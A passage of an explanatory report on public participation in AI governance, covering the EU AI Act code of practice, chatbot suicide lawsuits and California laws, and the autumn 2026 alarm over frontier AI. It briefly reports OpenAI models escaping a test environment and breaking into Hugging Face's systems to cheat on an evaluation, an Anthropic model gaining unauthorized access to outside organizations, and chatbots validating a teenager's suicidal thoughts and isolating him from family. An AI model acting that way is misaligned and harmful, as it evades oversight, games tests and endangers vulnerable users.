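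The insiders described meetings in which ordinary participants couldn't unmute themselves or type comments and could react only with emojis. Participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on one another's. Officials normally considered the ten with the most votes, though sources said they sometimes avoided controversial ones. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot could pass before participants had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up to find allies.

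The campaigners also objected that the three consultancies supporting the AI Office had ties to large AI developers. The consultancies helped run the process and, according to insiders, summarized some of the written comments. One of them, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award while it was supporting the AI Office. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest. The campaigners found no example of a consultant distorting a comment, so this objection is the weakest part of their case.

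The European Commission and the AI Office hadn't replied to the campaigners when the campaigners published. But the Commission had explained the separate workshops in its original call for participants, which described developers as the "main addressees" of the code. It also promised to send everyone minutes of the workshops. The explanation is reasonable, because the people who have to apply a rule often know whether it is practical. But it doesn't explain why, according to the campaigners' sources, participants never received the minutes, or why civil society had to wait until after the third draft for its own workshop. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said that officials were by then telling participants that only minor changes were possible.

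In its formal opinion of 1 August 2025, the Commission found that the finished code took due account of the people it affected. MediaLaws points out that the opinion largely left out the complaints about procedure. The chairs also dealt mainly with the content of the drafts in their published explanations, though they admitted that time had been short.

Other participants and observers were more positive. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), the consumer organization BEUC welcomed the openness of the process. Torchio and Goodger, of the European Policy Centre, thought the Commission had mostly managed the process skilfully, although experts in the working groups reported much less transparency from about the third draft onwards. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some people praised the drafting as inclusive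 but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers.

The fast timetable affected some participants much more than others. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people following the whole process. The third draft arrived nearly a month late, without warning, and with a deadline 19 days away. A company with a large policy team could divide up the chapters and still do its other work. MediaLaws adds that the timetable excluded people who couldn't give the process their full working day, such as some disabled people and single mothers.

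The evidence of unequal access is strong because the Commission itself announced the separate workshops. Whether participation was a sham also depends on what happened to the text, and the campaigners published ten weeks before the final version, so they could not have assessed it.

### What happened to each demand

| Demand | Main supporters | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers assess risks to fundamental rights and from child sexual abuse material | Civil society | Optional | Developers must analyse whether such risks are systemic |
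| Tell the public more | Civil society | Little required, according to critics | Developers must publish summaries |
| Have independent experts assess models | Civil society | Narrower than before | Required, with an exemption |
| Take large-scale illegal discrimination off the compulsory list | Google and Microsoft | Granted | Still not named on the list |
| Soften the copyright duties | AI developers | Largely granted | Partly granted |

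**Fundamental rights and child abuse material.** The second draft divided risks into two tiers. Developers had to deal with the first, which included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, but could choose whether to consider the second, which included risks to fundamental rights. In the third draft, the chairs added child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent to the optional tier. They argued that other parts of the Act and other EU laws were better suited to these problems, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

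Sixteen organizations and individuals objected in *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology. They argued that developers would now choose which risks to examine instead of investigating what risks existed. This would also weaken other safeguards, since an outside assessor would look only at the risks the developer had chosen. The chairs had justified the change partly by pointing to safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child abuse content.

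The two sides also disagreed about the law. On one reading, a risk counts as systemic only if it arises from a model's most advanced capabilities. This would exclude the risk of abusive images, because older and weaker models can produce them too. The signatories argued that the Act also covers models whose impact is equally serious, and cited a letter in which the politicians who had negotiated the Act agreed.

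The chairs dropped the two tiers in the final text. Signatories must now analyse whether other risks, including child sexual abuse material and harm to mental health, are systemic, and document the analysis. They can still decide that a risk isn't systemic. The change was a gain for civil society, but a smaller one than adding these risks to the compulsory list would have been.

xAI signed the code's safety chapter, yet Grok was posting sexualized images of children by the end of 2025. This wasn't a fair test of the code's wording, because the AI Office had no power at the time to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The EU's later ban on "nudification" tools addresses the problem more directly and also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

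CAIDP, an AI policy organization in three of the working groups, complained that the third draft required developers to publicly disclose only their "contact details". In the final version, developers of the most capable models must publish summaries of their findings on systemic risk. They don't have to give the AI Office a full report until they release a model, so neither officials nor the public can use these documents to object before the release.

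**External assessment.** The third draft narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation and dropped performance indicators, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). The final version requires outside evaluation of new models with systemic risk and gives the evaluators free access to the most capable versions. Models that are "similarly safe" to ones that already comply are exempt. Torchio and Goodger expect few companies to use this exemption, because companies like to present each new model as different from the last. That may be optimistic, since a company can advertise a model as more capable and still argue that it is no more dangerous.

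Supporters of outside scrutiny also lost something at the last stage, when the chairs removed protections for whistleblowers.

Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The chairs made this change in the third draft, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Torchio and Goodger date it to the second, but Corporate Europe Observatory's account is more detailed and quotes the companies' papers. The matching wording suggests that the companies coordinated or copied a common source. It doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, because the chairs may have found the argument convincing. The final text mentions fundamental rights in general, but Torchio and Goodger were still asking the AI Office to add discrimination by name.

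**Copyright.** Early drafts called for developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. The third draft instead called for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. The final text mostly covers material that developers collect by crawling the web, which leaves out other sources such as posts by a platform's own users. Yet Torchio and Goodger also say that the final text makes developers responsible for showing that they respect copyright, a responsibility that Google and Microsoft had opposed.

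Industry didn't always get its way. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, complained in *EU AI Act* that the third draft still had a compulsory list of systemic risks, which the company had objected to since the first.

### The power to refuse

The charities in Brussels could only advise, like the people consulted in Amsterdam, while developers could refuse to sign the code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that a code without the big companies' signatures would be "a joke", so the drafters had to offer those companies enough to get them to sign. Reporters Without Borders walked out in protest. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them, though one representative worried that by staying they were helping officials "rubber stamp" it.

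*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argues that some people in the EU judged the code's success by whether big companies signed it, which allowed those companies to bargain by threatening not to sign. It also reports that leading US companies got private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the drafting. The US government also applied pressure with a letter opposing the code, according to Euronews (2025).

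Under Article 56, the Commission can give a code general validity throughout the EU, or write common rules itself if no adequate code is ready. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati urged it to be willing to go ahead without the companies. Because the Commission had these powers, the concessions to industry were partly a political choice.

Civil society's most useful allies were probably the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act, because they could say with authority what they had meant by systemic risk. The chairs dropped the optional tier after both groups had written to Virkkunen, so the timing doesn't show which letter mattered more.

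### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code's "over-reach" would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe. But Nemitz and Oueslati note that Meta had announced its refusal in February 2025, before the third draft, so its decision can't have depended on the final wording.

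### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict a model's sale, and companies face fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It began enforcement with a team of 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, far fewer than the 250 employees that Torchio and Goodger counted at the UK's AI Security Institute a year earlier.

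Two signatories had already experienced serious incidents. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

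The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of the most advanced models how they secure those models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Outside evaluation was among the points civil society had pressed hardest, and companies are now legally obliged to answer questions about it.

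*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Some lawyers say that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the incidents fell into a gap that Torchio and Goodger identified in September 2025, when they warned that the code had no measures to reduce systemic risk from models that developers were still using only internally. They wanted developers to send the AI Office interim reports before release.

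In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. Three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties still rely on what companies report about themselves.

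None of this shows whether the code has made models safer. There might have been more incidents without it, and comparing signatories with Meta wouldn't settle the question, because Meta has to obey the same Act. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July how its safety work matches the code. But the chairs had borrowed from frameworks that companies already used, so a good match may mean only that OpenAI was already doing much of what the code requires. The clearest effect so far is that officials have specific commitments to ask about and the legal power to insist on an answer.

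The public has also gained formal ways to take part since the drafting ended. Anyone can now use a complaint tool to report suspected breaches of the rules that the AI Office enforces, and people who work with AI developers have a confidential whistleblowing channel. The channel partly replaces what the chairs removed from the code, although confidential reporting isn't the same as protection from dismissal. In November 2026, members of the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs. Her organization had signed the letter about the third draft. The other co-chair represents commercial interests.

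### Participation in technical standards

The code is partly a stopgap while two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards under the Act. Torchio and Goodger expected this to take up to three years. Standards bodies traditionally deal with matters such as machine safety or the chemicals in toys. AI standards also involve social questions, such as how much discrimination a system must avoid, on which engineers have no special authority.

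Civil society seems to have had less access to the standards bodies than to the drafting of the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) describes the standards bodies as historically dominated by industry, with large technology companies in "the driving seat" on AI. The code, by contrast, had an open call, independent authors and several rounds of comment. The comparison is only rough because it relies heavily on a campaign group that also condemned the code's drafting.

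Standards have one procedural advantage over codes of practice, because a 2012 EU regulation governs how standards bodies work. No EU law sets out how to draft a code of practice, so the Commission could decide who attended which meeting and who saw which draft. Torchio and Goodger want the Commission to adopt written rules on transparency and fair representation before it organizes the drafting of another code. The current code is due for review by 2027.

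## Bereaved parents and the laws on companion chatbots

In the United States, parents whose children died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots have spoken for themselves, whereas in Brussels charities and campaign groups spoke for people whom AI might harm. Since 2024 the parents have sued the companies, testified in Congress and pressed for state laws on companion chatbots. These are AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user over many sessions, a description that can also fit general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

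### Two families go to court

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had formed a romantic attachment to one of its chatbots, and she alleged that the app caused his death. Her claims included wrongful death, a defective product and unfair trade practices (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*). She also sued the company's two founders and Google. Google replied that it was only an investor and service provider.

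The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, and that an app isn't a "product" under liability law. The developers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to the Free Speech Center. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She ruled that Garcia could treat the app as a product in claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not in claims about ideas the characters expressed. She also said she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE objects in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she gave the issue "only a cursory analysis", although courts had barred similar claims against other media for decades.

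Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died that April. They alleged that over several months ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

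OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI argued that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which restricted use by minors and told users not to depend on the chatbot's answers. The terms are a weak defence on safety, because a company that expects teenagers to use its product can't protect them with a document few of them will read.

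### What a lawsuit can reveal

Outside testers can question a chatbot and record its answers, but they can't see what it said to one teenager over several months, whether the company's systems detected the danger, or what staff decided to do about it. Discovery in a lawsuit can force a company to hand over this kind of evidence, as it forced the Detroit police to do.

In the Raine case, both sides rely on the same chat history. The parents cite ChatGPT's harmful replies, while OpenAI says a full reading supports its account. A court can read the whole history, not just the parts each side selects. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, says OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing and twice changed its Model Spec to make the chatbot engage in discussions of self-harm (Asianet Newsable). Outsiders can compare published versions of the Model Spec, but they would need internal records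 to learn why OpenAI changed it or which tests, if any, it skipped.

A settlement can keep such evidence from becoming public. Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and on 15 October she ended the case permanently. The court file doesn't include the terms. Three other families' suits against Character Technologies also ended that month after settlements. Settling may be good for the families, but the public learns much less than it would from a trial.

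Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, because the company had also struggled to earn revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*, 2025). In January 2026 a judge joined 13 cases, including the Raines', in one proceeding, where the plaintiffs can share discovery. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers objected (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By August another judge had only got as far as approving the lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

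States have since brought their own suits against OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other users that its products were safe when they weren't. That argument depends less on proving what caused any one death than the families' suits do. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

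### From testimony to SB 243

In September 2025 the parents' complaints reached two federal bodies. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Five days later Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee. In her written testimony (Garcia, 2025), she criticized design features such as a memory that builds a psychiatric profile of a child, and she attached documents from her lawsuit.

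California acted sooner than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a bill by State Senator Steve Padilla, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has these main requirements:

- **All users:** A company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have, and publish, a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service.
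- **Known minors:** The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.
- **Reporting:** From July 2027 the company must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals it made and which protocols it uses.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal costs, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law does not assign a state agency to enforce it. Families can therefore enforce the rules directly, but only after someone has been hurt, much as Detroit residents could sue only after a wrongful arrest.

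The reporting requirement is also a poor measure of safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. A high count could mean that a chatbot recognizes danger well, or that it keeps a distressed person talking between referrals. An earlier draft also required regular outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers removed that requirement after technology companies objected to the cost and the risk of disclosing confidential information.

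### A veto, a ballot proposal and Adam's Law

In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. He said it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether. Early in 2026 the bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI in proposing a set of chatbot rules as a state ballot measure. Other child safety and civil society groups objected to the measure's contents and to a company helping to write its own rules. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then halted the effort.

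The proposal still influenced the next law, SB 1119, which sought to build on the ballot measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, although it grew partly out of a proposal by the company his parents were suing. His parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The Senate passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI also supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

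| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| **Main start date** | January 2026 | July 2027 |
| **Whom the child protections cover** | Users the company knows are minors | Every user, unless the company determines ages |
| **Response to a crisis** | Referral to a crisis service | For an imminent threat, an alert to a linked parent or a direct way to reach a crisis line |
| **Default settings for children** | Break reminders | No notifications or lasting memory of conversations, and limits on time |
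| **Outside checks** | Yearly reports to the state | Independent audits, with findings sent to the attorney general |

The law also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful output, including excessive flattery and messages that isolate a child from family and friends. Families can sue over several kinds of violations.

The row on crises follows *Adam's Law*, a law firm analysis by Eichen and Leong (2026). Lecher reported that companies would have to alert parents, but Eichen and Leong say that companies can instead connect the child with a crisis line. A June 2026 draft had gone further, requiring an alert to a linked parent within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of any of several serious harms.

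New York enacted a law in October 2026. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, it bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill built on the wording of AB 1064, whose approach Newsom had rejected in California. Federal lawmakers have been slower. When Adam's Law passed, Padilla said that California was filling a "regulatory void".

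### Which changes came before the law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue, and OpenAI describes safeguards it hopes to improve |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 |
| 17 October 2025 | Meta announces parental controls for its chatbots |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces a bar on open-ended chat for minors |
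| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |

OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the Raines sued and nearly six weeks before Newsom signed SB 243. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory and get an alert if the system detects acute distress. Character.AI announced its ban after the signing, but SB 243 didn't require it to exclude any users.

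The timing suggests that lawsuits and publicity had more effect on these two decisions than the wording of SB 243. The pending bill and the federal inquiry may still have contributed, since companies could see that regulation was coming. Character.AI's bar came a year after Garcia sued and five months after she won the right to continue her lawsuit, so a single lawsuit doesn't always produce a quick response.

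The laws can still make voluntary changes harder to undo. A company can later remove parental controls it added after bad publicity, but from July 2027 companies that let children use their chatbots in California will have to provide many of these protections.

### Do the safeguards work?

In August 2025, before OpenAI introduced its parental controls, the research institute RAND published a test of three chatbots, including ChatGPT. Its researchers sorted questions about suicide by how dangerous a direct answer would be. Fortune (2025) reported that all three chatbots regularly refused to answer the six highest-risk questions and usually suggested contacting a hotline, a professional or a friend. They were less consistent with slightly less direct questions, and ChatGPT answered some that the researchers thought it should have treated as warning signs.

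This test used separate questions, whereas the lawsuits describe conversations that lasted for months. Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations were a little closer to those in the lawsuits, and in them GPT-5-mini detected crises better than GPT-4o did. But GPT-5 itself could still miss harm that built up over a long conversation.

None of these results show whether parental controls help. That depends on whether families turn them on, whether teenagers get around them, and whether the alerts are accurate. A study would need to follow linked accounts over time or use realistic test accounts, and count both missed crises and false alarms.

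False alarms matter because few users are in immediate danger at any moment. Suppose 100 of 100,000 teenage users are in such danger, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It would send alerts about 90 teenagers in danger and 999 who weren't, so only about one alert in twelve would be right. Adam's Law reduces this problem by limiting the duty to credible and imminent threats, but a detector that strict may miss a child whose condition is slowly getting worse.

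### The objections

The families' critics reasonably question whether chatbots caused the deaths. About half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, according to a Minnesota attorney general's report that the Assembly committee cites, so some teenagers who die by suicide would have used one even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. Lawsuits also collect the worst cases, so they can't show how often chatbots cause harm or prevent it. But a teenager's history of suicidal thoughts doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because a product that validates despair could be most dangerous to someone already at risk. A legislature can also reasonably bar chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves, even if it hasn't established what caused a particular death.

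Laws that respond to extreme cases may also restrict ordinary use. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the June draft's limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. It also pointed out that SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether it was working. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce supported the bill's aim but opposed it without amendments. The coalition later argued that companies couldn't consistently apply a ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers, and that children differ too much for a single standard of psychological harm. Vague rules could lead cautious companies to exclude teenagers, including those who get some comfort from a chatbot.

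Age checks reduce privacy for adults as well as children, because a company can't identify minors without sorting everyone. Under Adam's Law, chatbot apps will mostly use an age bracket passed on by the user's phone or computer, which reveals relatively little. This may not work in a web browser, so companies may need another method there. California's proposed rules would allow facial analysis, official identification or cryptographic proof of age. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't use government identification and to delete the age data afterwards. A company can avoid age checks in California by giving every user the child protections, but adults would then face limits designed for children.

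### Why these parents were heard

The parents had detailed evidence of what the chatbots had said, whereas a family that Allegheny County's software scores as high-risk may never see the score or learn how it affected a caseworker. The parents could also bring claims that courts already recognized, for wrongful death or a defective product.

The parents also had help from experienced organizations. The Raines' lawyers came from Edelson PC and the Tech Justice Law Project, and the non-profit Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes the center's work as an expert consultant on the launch of their case. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about harmful conversations with children, citing other parents' reports. Earlier campaigns over social media had made many of the same arguments and given lawyers and lawmakers a model to follow.

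Lawmakers could easily imagine themselves in the parents' position. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote Adam's Law, said that all of its supporters who were raising teenagers knew the youth mental health crisis from daily life. By contrast, few officials are likely to have been the subject of a child-welfare investigation based partly on a risk score, or to have worried about being falsely matched when they used face recognition in a mostly Black city.

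The parents' demands were also easier to grant than those of many other groups. Opponents of face recognition in Detroit and of Smart Check in Amsterdam wanted officials to give up those systems. Adam's Law lets companies keep offering chatbots to children if they add protections, so OpenAI could support it. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which could have kept many minors off chatbots altogether, despite the same public sympathy.

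The new laws help some bereaved families more than others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims from the lawyers' request to join the cases. Two concerned teenagers aged 16 and 17, and three concerned adults aged 23, 26 and 48. SB 243's suicide protocol covers adults, but most of the stronger protections in Adam's Law are for children. The group Oakland Privacy had asked lawmakers to extend the bill to all users.

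## Public alarm over frontier AI in autumn 2026

The alarm that spread in autumn 2026 was about a feared catastrophe in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) builds AI that escapes human control and kills everyone. Unlike the deaths the bereaved parents could point to, this hadn't happened, and members of the public can't test for it by using a chatbot. Several developers changed what they did that autumn, but some of the relevant events came before the alarm.

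| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause frontier development |
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that models escaped from tests |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| Mid-September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
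| 9 October | OpenAI confirms that it fired three safety researchers |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| 3 November | US midterm elections |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces four outside assessors |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a training delay |

### One resignation and 100 million views

Coxon resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic because he thought AI could cause human extinction. PBS reported his complaint that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. His post on X had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. The difference is too large to dismiss, although the counts cover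 different periods and viewing a post doesn't mean agreeing with it.

Two Anthropic employees publicly backed some of what Coxon said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making models behave as intended. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports Hubinger's personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%, alongside the view that current models are low-risk.

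Critics replied that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours established firms, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) recounts. This objection is weak against Coxon himself, who told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. But his sincerity doesn't make his forecast right, and nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction by trying to reproduce it, as they can with a flaw report.

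### What the polls asked

AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held this view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. The question was about speed, so the result doesn't show that 64% would support a ban, or a delay that required them to give something up. A developer that wanted to satisfy them would have to guess what they would accept.

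In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It is easy to say yes to that wording because "could" covers remote possibilities and the total combines mild worry with serious fear. Someone who puts the danger at 1% might reasonably be included.

Our World in Data cites the Quinnipiac result in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), which compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. American opinion clearly leans negative, but any one percentage is a poor guide to how strongly people feel. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

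None of these figures shows how much Coxon's post changed opinion. Measuring that would require asking similar samples the same question before and after 8 September.

### What petitions and protests obtained

Petitions usually show what people want more clearly than polls do, though early ones on AI risk were vague. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority". It proposed no specific action, so it is hard to tell whether the signatories got what they wanted.

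Later campaigns were more specific. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, but the United States has not adopted a ban.

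According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, an open letter in summer 2026 called for controls on the pace of AI development. Amodei proposed something similar in September, which brought the letter closer to success. The same issue describes nationwide protests in July against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. People oppose data centres for many reasons, including their electricity bills, so these protests don't measure fear of extinction. The protesters lost at the national level. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump backed building more data centres on the day he unveiled the accord with AI companies.

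The MisAnthropic Statement, a petition criticizing the risks Anthropic was taking, came out on 18 November, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. By 24 November the petition had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). The share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name refers to AI generally, because Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is voluntary,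 though Trump called it "morally binding" (Webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026).

Public alarm may have hastened the accord. Two weeks earlier, Trump had been resisting calls for a slowdown and attacking Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). But the White House had already drawn up an AI framework by August and decided not to publish it, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* noted at the time. And in June, the government had restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after release, without a national outcry to prompt it.

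Most Americans in the AP-NORC poll had said that AI was already moving too fast. If the accord was a response to public opinion, it left out this complaint, which was the most common one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they have to meet any common standard. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but it will take longer to find out whether the auditors have any influence.

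### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers. OpenAI gave its account a week later, after the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

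OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

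Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't disclose, and companies need to keep some secrets. But the secrecy also means that other employees can't tell what they are allowed to share. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That would matter to the public, who often learn what happens inside a developer only when an employee speaks up.

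The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI announced the first four monitors about five weeks later. The letter may have made that promise harder to break, but OpenAI had made it before the letter appeared.

### Experts inside the companies

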